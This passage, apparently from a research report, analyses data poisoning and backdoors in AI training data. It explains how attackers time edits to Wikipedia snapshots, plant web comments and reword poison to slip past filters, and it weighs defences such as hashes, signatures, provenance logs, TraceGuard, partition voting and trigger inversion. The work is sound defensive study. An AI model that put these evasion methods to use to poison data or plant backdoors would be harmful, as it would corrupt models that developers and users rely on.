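| VGG Face | None |

A published hash helps only if someone checks it. FaceScrub and PubFig had no official download tool, so people wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset could verify the hashes. The one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a second script.

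A hash can also cover the wrong data. LAION had already released a version of LAION-5B with hashes, but they covered each picture's address and caption, which an attacker can't change, rather than the picture itself.

The new hashes for LAION-400M may not show that a picture is the one LAION found with the caption in 2021. Nobody had saved the original picture files, so the hashes presumably come from a later download and would show only that a picture has not changed since then.

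### Two ways to protect a snapshot

Hashes don't help against frontrunning poisoning, because the bad edit is already in the snapshot by the time anyone computes its hash. Carlini and colleagues instead proposed two ways to make an attacker keep a bad edit live longer.

The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when the copying program will reach a particular one. The share of articles protected is then:

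*protected share* = 1 − *Δ* ÷ *T*

Here *Δ* is how long a bad edit lasts and *T* is how long the copying takes. On the English Wikipedia, bad edits lasted 2.5 hours on average. If the copying took 24 hours, copying articles in random order would protect about 90% of them (1 − 2.5/24).

Random order would cut an attacker's chance of success by about two thirds, if the 10% left unprotected here is compared with the 32% of bad edits that lasted more than an hour. An hour is about how far off an attacker's prediction could be. The defence seems worse than none when the 10% is compared with the 6.5% of articles that Carlini and colleagues estimated an attacker could poison under the old procedure. That comparison is less fair, because the 6.5% was a deliberately cautious minimum and the 10% is a simple average.

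The protection is weaker if the attacker uses several accounts to restore the edit after each reversal. Four edits that last 2.5 hours each would cover 10 of the 24 hours and raise the chance of success to about 42%. Random order also helps only if the program copies different articles at different times. Wikimedia's new exports may use roughly the same cut-off time for every article, in which case shuffling the order would not help.

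The second defence is a holding period. Wikimedia would copy an article, hold the copy for a day, and apply trusted editors' corrections from that day before publishing the copy. It would ignore other people's changes, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete or reverse selected passages.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that volunteers reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. If an attacker made 100 bad edits five minutes before the copy, holding the snapshot for a day instead of publishing it at once would cut the number that survive from about 50 to about 10. The benefit is smaller if the attacker has to edit an hour early to be safe, because only about 32 of the 100 edits would reach the snapshot even without the delay. For a snapshot that comes out once a month, a day's delay seems minor.

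Using both defences would probably not help much more than using one, because both mainly stop the edits that volunteers notice quickly and let through the same longer-lasting ones. If a tenth of bad edits last longer than a day, they contribute at least 2.4 hours (0.1 × 24) to the average, nearly all of the 2.5 hours in the first calculation.

A careful attacker could edit articles that few people watch, or a language edition with few moderators. They could also make changes that look correct to a human reader but affect what a model learns. The NSA gives hidden watermarks as an example.

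### Pages with no trusted original

Carlini and colleagues found that neither hashes nor a holding period would work for a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted original to hash and no moderators to correct the copy.

Researchers have suggested relying on agreement between sources, and the NSA now recommends this for crawled data. For instance, a developer could accept a picture and caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one.

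The number of sites making a claim is a poor measure of agreement when one organisation can run many of them, as with the Pravda network. Independent sites also copy one another, as many did with the Chinese state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues traced. A developer would have to find the copies and count them as one source, which is difficult when sites translate or reword the text. Requiring several sites to agree would also remove accurate information that only one site has published, such as a specialist's own measurements of a camping stove.

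### Unchanged data can still be bad

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not that the file was sound to begin with. If a stranger posts a false comment under the stove review before the crawler arrives, the curator will hash the page with the comment in it. Every later download of the stored page will include the false comment and still pass the check.

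The risk of certifying a replaced item is greater if time passes between finding the item and hashing it. For example, some of COYO-700M's pictures were already on expired domains the day the dataset came out. If its curators had computed exact hashes just before the release, they could have certified a new owner's pictures alongside the old captions. A curator should compute the hash from the same download that supplied the caption. Somebody still has to judge the content separately, with filters or by reading it.

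### Signatures and public logs

An intruder who can change a dataset's list can replace the hashes as well as the addresses. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The curator computes the signature from the list with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if even one entry has changed. A valid signature also shows whose key was used to sign the list, but someone who steals the key can sign a poisoned list that passes the same check.

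The NSA recommends that curators digitally sign the original version of a dataset and that anyone who later changes it sign the new version. It recommends the same for data used in fine-tuning and preference training. It also recommends using signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge.

Those signatures often take up several thousand bytes each, so signing every document separately would be wasteful. At 3,000 bytes each, signatures for the 3.15 billion documents in the Dolma 3 training mix would fill about 9.5 terabytes. The usual solution is a tree of hashes. Software hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which is the only one the curator signs. To prove that a document belongs to the dataset, the curator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. For 3.15 billion documents, the tree has 32 levels,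 so the proof takes about one kilobyte.

Web browsers already use such trees in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to these logs. Each log is a growing tree of hashes, and outsiders can check that its operator has not altered or removed earlier entries. Several major browsers reject a certificate that comes without evidence of logging. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it would be hard to keep secret.

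Carlini and colleagues propose something similar for training data. A maintainer would log the addresses, captions and hashes in a dataset, so that an intruder could not secretly send one developer a poisoned list while everyone else received a clean one. They also suggest logging the code of download tools, because someone could tamper with a tool to make it skip the hash check or add a malicious module.

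The proofs would require very little work from developers, but somebody would have to run the logs and others would have to monitor them. Monitoring is easier for certificates, because website owners know which certificates they requested and can recognise a false one. Few people could recognise a false caption among billions, so a log of training data would be more useful for detecting changes to a list than for detecting wrong entries.

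### Provenance records and inventories

Besides signing the finished dataset, a developer can keep a provenance record of how it was made. The NSA recommends a signed database where people can add entries but can't change old ones without being detected. For the stove picture, the first entry would give its web address, collection date and hash. If the developer later saves a cropped version, that version gets its own entry noting the change. The software checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the NSA advises the developer to stop the training and audit the whole database.

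Storage is the most obvious cost. A developer who permanently saves a cropped copy and a mirrored copy of every picture needs about three times the space. Temporary changes made during training don't need a separate entry. The NSA also accepts that developers may have to delete old material, which conflicts with a database that only grows. A developer could delete the file but keep its hash, so that the record still shows the file existed. Interrupting training for an audit could be more expensive than the storage, since an idle cluster of AI chips keeps costing its owner money.

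A record that starts when the developer receives a file doesn't cover the file's earlier history. The NSA therefore also recommends content credentials, which are signed details attached to a picture or other media file. They can record who made the file, which tools they used and what edits followed. In principle, this could solve part of the problem with Conceptual Captions 3M, because a website that recompressed a picture could sign a note saying so, and the developer could keep the new file. But this would work only if websites added such notes and preserved existing credentials, and older pictures have no credentials. The NSA quotes a warning that credentials alone can't show whether the content is true.

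A simpler measure is to keep an inventory of every training source, with the date and hash of each copy and the models trained on it. An inventory doesn't prevent poisoning, but it helps developers investigate it. If researchers expose another network like Pravda, a developer with an inventory can look up how many of its pages each model learned from. Without one, the developer would have to search all the old training data, if it still exists.

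People outside the company rarely see such a list. NIST (2025) observes that few developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, reveal key details about their data sources. Usually no single organisation controls all the data behind such a model, so even an honest list depends on records that others kept.

### What official bodies advise and what the law requires

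None of the American guidance on these methods is binding. The European Union's AI Act will create legal duties for certain systems only, and these duties do not apply yet. The Act's main high-risk categories are the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (Annex I).

| Document | Whom it addresses | What it covers | Force |
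|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance led by the NSA, May 2025 | Mainly organisations that use AI, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure | Hashes, signatures, provenance records, certification by suppliers | Advice |
| AI 100-2, the taxonomy from NIST, March 2025 | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Checking downloads against hashes, records of origin and integrity | Voluntary |
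| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems that involve training models on data | Data governance, including how data was collected and where it came from | Law, not yet applicable |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Law, not yet applicable |

The joint guidance, which the NSA (2025) announced on 22 May, is the most specific of the four. Besides the technical measures, it recommends that organisations consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify formally that their products contain no known compromised data. This would at least make suppliers check for such data and give customers a commitment to hold them to. But because the certificate would cover only known problems, it would not reveal a backdoor that nobody has found.

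The agencies ask more of curators, who should certify as best they can that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. A curator of billions of web pages probably could not honestly certify this.

If an organisation lacks the resources to check crawled data properly, the agencies advise against using it "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented". This suggests that in May 2025 they did not think an adequate system existed. They also say it is currently impractical to prescribe exact filtering methods for foundation model developers, and ask these developers to do their best and, ideally, provide evidence that their filters work.

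The guidance also suggests countering a small number of poisoned examples by adding more clean data until the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this advice for backdoors, but it may still work for false claims that the added text contradicts.

NIST recommends checking the hashes of downloads as a basic precaution against hijacked domains. For the data as a whole, it suggests combining dataset cleaning with cryptographic proof of origin and integrity, an idea it takes from the final report of the US National Security Commission on AI. It says its guidance is not legally binding and that it's unclear how well such measures will work as attacks improve.

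The EU's rules set duties without prescribing a method such as hashing. Article 10, in the amended text published by the European Commission, requires data governance practices that cover "data collection processes and the origin of data". A provider who can't say where its training data came from would struggle to show that it complies. But a record of origin doesn't prove that nobody has changed the data since.

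Article 15 deals more directly with poisoning, naming data poisoning and requiring measures against it "where appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which is not legally binding, summarises the article as calling for measures against cyberattacks, including data and model poisoning, with technical solutions suited to the system's risks and context. Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also gives data poisoning as an example of an attack on AI, in the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and says that providers of high-risk systems should take suitable measures, such as security controls.

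These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

Even then, they may not apply directly to the company that collected the web data. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to an AI system as a whole, of which a model is only one component. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model. The software company would be responsible for the tool's security, although it may have no way to inspect the pages the model learned from. It would depend on the model's developer for records or assurances, much as in the NSA's guidance.

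The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal problems and shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions for both these models and high-risk systems.

Providers also have little official detail on what level of protection is appropriate. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published a guide to the robustness requirements, but it is not binding either. The guide offers practical recommendations to use until the EU approves harmonised standards. One of the most relevant of these standards, on accuracy and robustness, was still a draft when AESIA wrote the guide.

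## Can poisoned documents be found, or their influence limited, before the model is finished?

A developer who has recorded where every document came from still has to decide which documents to trust. Suppose a dataset has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents but wrongly removes 0.1% of the clean ones. It will remove about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones. Only about one in 400 of the removed documents is poisoned, so nobody should treat removal as evidence against an author. But the developer can spare a thousandth of the clean text, since ordinary quality filters discard far more. Two or three poisoned documents remain, and in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment even 100 failed to plant a backdoor.

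The attacker can respond by planting more. If *n* poisoned documents have to survive and the filter catches a share *r* of them, the number that must reach the filter is:

*n* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs 25,000 for 250 to remain. An attacker who puts the poison in comments then has to try about 19 million pages, instead of the 190,000 implied by the estimate from Graf and colleagues. A weaker filter helps much less. The attacker needs 2,500 documents if the filter removes 90% of them, and only 500 if it removes half.

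This calculation assumes that the filter has an independent 99% chance of catching each document. In practice, documents written to the same recipe tend to pass or fail together. A filter could average 99% by catching all the poison in 99 attacks and none in the hundredth. An attacker with a copy of the filter can try different recipes until one passes, and then needs hardly any extra documents. Graf and colleagues gained little by rewording comments to pass ordinary quality filters. Rewording would probably make more difference against a filter designed to find poison, because that filter would have to judge the planted text itself.

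### Strange text and repeated text

The simplest detectors look for text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. They might well have caught the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, because those documents ended in hundreds of random tokens. But poison can be more predictable than clean data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested a perplexity filter on poisoned training data for three tasks, and on all three the typical poisoned input had lower perplexity than the typical clean one. With false alarms held below 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison on one task and none on the other two.

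A second filter used a model already trained on the poisoned data and flagged examples whose answers the model still predicted badly. It also failed, because the model had learned the poisoned answers especially well. On two of the tasks, practically every poisoned example was more predictable than every clean one. A defender could have caught them by removing the most predictable examples, but only by knowing in advance that the poisoned examples would be easier to predict rather than harder.

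Filters that look for a particular format can also miss poison that doesn't use it. Much of the poison in earlier pretraining attacks imitated chats, so a developer could search web text for the markers that separate the speakers. Hu and colleagues point out that their declarations have no such template, because they state the backdoor's rule in ordinary technical prose.

Removing duplicates limits how often an attacker can repeat the same text. However, when Graf and colleagues added a step that removes duplicate documents, just as many planted comments survived. The step compares whole documents, so it doesn't catch the same comment under two different articles. Comparing paragraphs would catch copied and pasted comments, but an attacker can easily use a language model to vary the wording. Hu and colleagues combined 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each and 50 styles of writing, which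 gives 500,000 different documents that all teach the same rule.

The poisoned documents still have to share a trigger and a behaviour, so a developer could look for phrases that are rare on the web as a whole but recur on unrelated sites. This might expose 500,000 poisoned documents, but 250 would be much harder to find, because many product codes, slogans and standard notices also recur a few hundred times in 100 million documents.

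### Outliers inside a model

Poison that looks normal to a reader may still look unusual inside a model. As a model processes an example, it turns the example into a list of numbers, called a representation. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes spectral signatures, a method that looks for an anomalous direction in these representations and removes the training examples that lie far along it. The steps are:

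1. Run every example through a trained model and record its representation, *h*.
2. Subtract the average representation, *m*.
3. Find the direction, *v*, in which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((*h* − *m*) · *v*)² and remove the examples with the highest scores.

The method works if the poisoned examples share a strong feature that the clean ones lack, because the direction of greatest variation then separates the two groups. Suppose a share *ε* of the examples is poisoned, and their representations lie a distance *d* from the clean average. They add about *εd*² to the variance in that direction. For the direction to stand out, this has to be larger than the variance *σ*² that the clean data already has in its most variable direction, so:

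*d* > *σ* ÷ √*ε*

For the method to work, the poison has to lie more than 10 standard deviations from the average if it makes up 1% of the data, and more than 600 if it is 250 documents among 100 million. The method is therefore better suited to a small labelled dataset, where a developer can examine one label at a time and the poison may be a large share of the examples with that label. Web text has no such labels, although a developer could sort it by topic first.

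Poison can get past defences even when it makes up a large share of the training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created fine-tuning data that defeated spectral signatures and ten other defences. They instructed a language model to admire a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer in which a keyword search or another model found a reference to the subject. Models trained on the remaining answers, on topics such as converting temperatures, still tended to name the subject as their favourite.

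One defence used a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked and which subject to look for. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, roughly the rate at which such filters wrongly flagged clean ones. The same kind of filter had caught every poisoned example in several cruder attacks. Filtering with spectral signatures was no more useful. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's chosen religion as its favourite in 72% of answers, compared with 66% when the researchers removed a tenth of the data at random.

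An outsider would struggle to use this attack through the web. In most of the tests, every example in the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. The attack is more of a danger to developers who take a whole fine-tuning dataset from someone else. The researchers didn't test whether people reading the data would notice anything wrong.

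### Tracing the influence of a document

Instead of asking which documents look odd, a developer can ask which ones taught the model a particular behaviour. The usual calculation relies on gradients. A gradient lists how much the model's error on an example would change if each weight changed slightly. If *L*(*z*) is the error on a training document *z*, one training step with learning rate *η* changes the weights by −*η*∇*L*(*z*). The error on some other text, *t*, then changes by approximately:

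−*η* × (∇*L*(*t*) · ∇*L*(*z*))

When the gradients for a training document *z* and an answer *t* point in similar directions, training on *z* makes the model better at producing *t*. If *t* is harmful, the developer can add up each document's effects over training and rank the documents by their totals.

Influence tracing requires a harmful answer to start from, and a hidden backdoor doesn't provide one until somebody discovers the trigger. It also requires calculating a gradient for every document, which takes about as much computation as training on the whole dataset again. It is therefore more useful for investigating a known problem than for screening a new crawl. However, a developer who notices strange behaviour halfway through training could use it to decide what to remove from the rest of the run.

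### TraceGuard

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to filter datasets of pictures paired with text, without needing gradients or a known harmful answer. They reason that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if they reinforce one another, so the examples must have something in common even if each looks normal. If an attacker attaches the same company name to many unrelated pictures, the captions will be much more alike than the pictures.

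The filter uses existing models to turn the picture and caption in each example into representations, and takes six measurements. For one, it finds the ten most similar pictures and checks whether their captions also resemble the example's caption. Others measure how common a phrase is across the dataset, and whether deleting it makes the caption fit the neighbouring pictures better. The filter combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many place an example in the most suspicious 10%. It then looks for a cut-off that separates examples with high counts from the rest, so the developer doesn't have to guess how much poison there is.

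Across 19 attack configurations, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best rival by this measure removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. When Li and colleagues trained models on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the configurations. In one of those 13, the attack succeeded only 0.02% of the time even without a filter, so that result is not evidence that the filter works.

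Removing most of the poison did not always stop the attack. In one configuration, the filter removed 91.3% of the poison, but the attack success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing all the poison reduced the rate to 1.55%, so the examples the filter missed were enough to sustain the attack.

The filter has other limits that matter more for web data:

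- **Low poison rates.** Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in one attack. The filter missed the poison at all four rates they tested below 5%, although it had caught all of it in the main test.
- **Attackers who know the filter.** In another attack, using two alternative wordings reduced the share of poison caught from 100% to 12.7%. The attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Evasion sometimes had a price, though. When the researchers disguised both the pictures and the text in a different attack, the filter caught only 1% of the poison, but the attack itself had fallen from an 87.4% success rate to 8.1% even without a filter.
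- **Clean datasets.** The filter removed between 5% and 10% of datasets that came from one source and contained no poison, and 20% of a mixture of those sources.

At a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, a developer with 100 million examples would lose 5.4 million good ones, rather than the 100,000 in the opening example. Many developers could still accept this, but the losses may fall unevenly on unusual subjects or sources. The filter's failure at low poisoning rates is more serious. It failed in that test when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned, and the replaced pictures in Carlini and colleagues' attacks on image models made up only about 0.005%. Li and colleagues measured the filter's running time only on datasets of up to about 600,000 examples and did not test it on text alone.

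### What a guarantee of detection covers

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) use a proof to argue that any change large enough to poison a model must also leave a statistical trace in the data.

They assume that the clean dataset is exchangeable, meaning its examples are equally likely to appear in any order. They prove that samples from an effectively poisoned source cannot be independent of samples from the clean one, and that a test can detect this. Their test, the Conformal Separability Test, belongs to a family of methods that use exchangeability to judge how unusual new examples are. If a new example comes from the same source as *n* old ones, it is equally likely to take any place when all *n* + 1 are ranked by strangeness, so it should be the strangest only one time in *n* + 1. A source whose new examples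 keep ranking near the top has probably changed.

The proof holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The test's running time grows manageably with the size of the data, whereas an earlier method with a guarantee could take exponentially long. On two standard image datasets, the test's rates of missed poison and false alarms were close to the best existing results. The largest gap was on a dataset of traffic signs, where its rate of missed poison was 1.2 percentage points higher than the best existing result.

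The guarantee is only that the test will do better than guessing, so a test that was right 51% of the time would meet it. It also applies only to a source that was once clean, so the developer needs a trusted sample from before the attack, which a maintained image collection might have but a general crawl of the web doesn't. Web text also changes for innocent reasons, as new events and products appear, and a test for change could easily flag these as poison. The formal definition covers attacks that use a trigger on labelled data, so the guarantee doesn't extend to detecting a false claim spread through ordinary articles.

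### Rewriting the whole corpus

A developer can also try to destroy poison without finding it. Some developers use a language model to rewrite noisy web pages in cleaner prose before training, and Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text. They inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed their quality filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then split the pages into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

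| Poison | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Pages that still had it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Unsafe answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Unsafe answers after a trigger | The unsafe content | 70.0% |
| Favouring one company over a competitor | The claim | 65.3% |

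Rewriting removed almost all the artificial text. By the earlier formula, an attacker who wanted 250 gibberish documents in the rewritten data would have to start with nearly 21,000. To get 250 documents with claims about companies, about 380 would be enough. This is expected, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text, and a false claim misleads through its meaning. The question-and-answer layout survived less often, in only 34.3% of the pages with claims about companies.

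Rewriting removed the trigger from most of the pages with unsafe answers but left the harmful content. This can break the backdoor, but a model might still learn from the pages as ordinary bad examples. Hu and colleagues' declarations could be harder to break, because a faithful paraphrase is meant to preserve the rule they state. Nobody has reported testing this. Graf and colleagues checked only the rewritten text and did not train a model on it.

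Draganov and colleagues trained models on paraphrased data, which weakened their attack but did not stop it. GPT-4.1 named the chosen religion in 44% of answers after paraphrasing, compared with 64% after random removal. Rewriting also requires running a language model over every document, and some accurate details will be lost or changed. If the developer trains on the original pages as well as the rewritten ones, the poison in the originals remains.

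### Treating comments differently from articles

Since most filters judge whole pages, Graf and colleagues suggest three other ways to limit planted comments, although they haven't tested any of them.

One proposal is for text extractors to recognise comments and either drop them or filter them separately. Dropping every comment would almost completely prevent poisoning through comments, as long as the software recognised the comment section. It would also remove useful corrections and practical advice, and it would not work for forums, where visitors write nearly everything. A separate filter would preserve more, but rewording comments might help attackers get past it.

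Another proposal is to flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or to give them less weight in training. If the developer samples such pages at a tenth of the normal rate, an attacker will have to plant ten times as many documents to get the same number into the training data on average. But this also reduces the influence of honest writers on small sites, who may be the only source on some subjects. Attackers could also switch to sites that require registration, which accounted for most of the pages with comment systems in Graf and colleagues' count.

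Finally, they suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating new comments as riskier. A developer could leave out a new comment until a later crawl finds it still there, which would give moderators time to delete it. The developers of Dolma 3 did nearly the opposite by keeping the latest copy of each page. Waiting wouldn't help on abandoned sites, where nobody deletes anything, and it would also delay genuine comments.

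Website owners could also require accounts, limit how fast visitors can post and use tools that detect repetitive comments. These measures would not stop someone who runs the website, as the operators of the Pravda network do. For such sites, a developer has to judge whether the source is trustworthy instead of separating the comments from the article.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certified defence doesn't try to identify poison. It trains the model in a way that comes with a proof that a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained such a proof by splitting the data among many models:

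1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of *k* parts, based only on the example's own content.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. To classify a new input, all *k* models vote, and the most popular answer wins.

An example's part depends only on its own content, so adding a poisoned example cannot move any other example to a different part. The poisoned example can therefore affect only one model's vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that vote.

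Suppose the winning answer leads the runner-up by *g* votes. The attacker does the most damage by making a model switch from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After *ρ* poisoned examples, the lead is at least:

*g* − 2*ρ*

The prediction is therefore safe against about *g*/2 poisoned examples, with a small adjustment for ties. To withstand 250, the winner needs a lead of about 500, so the developer needs at least 500 models even if they all agree. If 70% vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the lead is half the number of models, so the developer needs about 1,000 models. Changing an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two models, so the defence withstands half as many edits.

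The same proof covers backdoors as long as the trigger would have no effect on models trained without poison, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023).

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). The last column shows how many added or removed examples the vote could provably withstand while classifying at least half of the test pictures correctly.

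| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 pictures) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 pictures) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn something about digits from 20 examples, and the combined vote of thousands of poor models can still be accurate. Photographs are harder to learn. Increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 raised the number of changes the vote could theoretically withstand from 25 to 125, but the number it actually withstood fell from 9 to 5. Each model then had only about 200 pictures to learn from, and the models disagreed too much for the winning answer to have a large lead.

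There may be no way to avoid this trade-off. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a dataset of *N*. Splitting the data comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. The limit would be low for language models because they need a great deal of text. If a model needed a tenth of the available documents to become useful, the conjecture implies that it could withstand only about ten poisoned documents, to within a constant factor.

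A rough calculation for pretraining gives a similar result. Dividing 11 trillion tokens among 500 models leaves 22 billion tokens for each. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 1.1 billion weights. The developer would have 500 small models instead of one large one, and would have to run all of them to answer each question.

However, a real attacker can rarely control a model with one document. If corrupting each of the 500 models still took about 250 poisoned documents, as Souly and colleagues' results suggest for a simple backdoor, an attacker would need more than 60,000 to control half of the votes. The proof doesn't guarantee this extra protection, but a developer could benefit from it.

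### From labels to sentences

Voting is straightforward when the models choose from a short list of labels. But a language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. If poison changes the third token, a guarantee about the fourth no longer holds, because it depends on the first three staying the same. Models can also word the same harmless answer in many ways, which splits the vote.

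Ghitu and Wicker (2026) address both problems in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. To deal with the dependence between tokens, they have all the models vote on each token before any model continues to the next, or vote on short phrases as a whole. To deal with the split votes, they ask how many examples an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful answer, rather than to change the answer at all.

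Suppose 500 models divide their votes equally among five harmless wordings. No wording has a lead, so Levine and Feizi's method guarantees nothing. But an attacker would need to control about 84 models to make a harmful sixth answer win, because all five wordings would have to lose votes until each had fewer than the harmful one.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a language model with a billion weights that chooses which software tool to use for a request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The copies' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a particular wrong tool. The method could guarantee at most 250 with 500 models.

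Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. With enough processors, the copies could run at the same time. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made answers about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

The guarantees were weaker for longer text. In preference training with 20 copies, ordinary voting guaranteed that one poisoned example could not change about the first six tokens of an answer. Against nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered less than one token on average. But real attacks were less successful than these worst-case limits allow. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, the most successful attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the vote.

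This is a step towards certified language models, but its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model. If that model had learned a backdoor from the web, every copy would probably have inherited it, and they could all vote for the attacker's answer. To extend the guarantee to web data, a developer would have to pretrain each of the 500 models on a separate part of the web.

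## Can a finished model be tested for poison and repaired?

Most organisations that use a model had no part in training it, so they can't filter its training data or split that data among hundreds of copies of the model. They can only examine the finished model. The TrojAI programme concentrated on this situation, as Reese and colleagues describe in its final report. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency, started the programme in 2020 and had research teams compete to tell sabotaged models from clean ones.

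### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A benchmark reveals a backdoor only if one of its questions contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a random sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10^15 such sequences. A benchmark with 10,000 questions of 100 tokens contains only about a million of them, so the chance that it includes the trigger is about one in a billion.

A tester is more likely to hit a trigger that occurs in ordinary requests, but can still miss it. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor works half the time, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 5% chance of setting it off. Even if it does, the tester would see one bad answer in 1,000, which looks like any other mistake. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that their poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

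In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. Averaged over four benchmarks, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of clean ones. Scores on a truthfulness benchmark shifted by up to 10%, and the researchers suggest treating such a shift as a warning. But they could detect it only by comparing each model with a clean twin they had trained on the same harmless examples, and testers in practice usually have no such twin.

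### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, a typical search has four steps:

1. Choose one of the classes the model can assign.
2. Add a patch to a set of clean pictures and adjust its pixels until the model puts nearly all of them in that class, while keeping the patch as small as possible.
3. Repeat this for every other class.
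4. Compare the patches. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model may have a backdoor.

Software can change a pixel gradually, but it can't turn one word into another in small steps. One TrojAI team, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, worked around this by replacing the unknown word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. The software adjusts the weights and gradually forces the mixture towards a single word.

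These searches can raise false alarms because clean models also have inputs that fool them. *DISTIL* (2025) notes that existing methods for image models can mistake such inputs for planted triggers. The Purdue team reduced false alarms by checking whether a suspected trigger merely imitated the normal differences between two classes. The check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

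The searches can also be slow. In a round on models that locate objects in pictures, teams had ten minutes per model, while several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. The Purdue team cut this to a few minutes by dropping unpromising candidates early.

### Looking inside the model

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. The tester trains a detector on models known to be clean or poisoned, and the detector learns statistical differences between their weights. Reese and colleagues found that this is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to distinguish from normal variation.

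Comparing a model with other models can also miss poison that came from the web. In a comment on the LessWrong post *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to…*, a reader points out that the reference models can share the same contamination. If two developers train on the same crawl, both of their models may have the backdoor.

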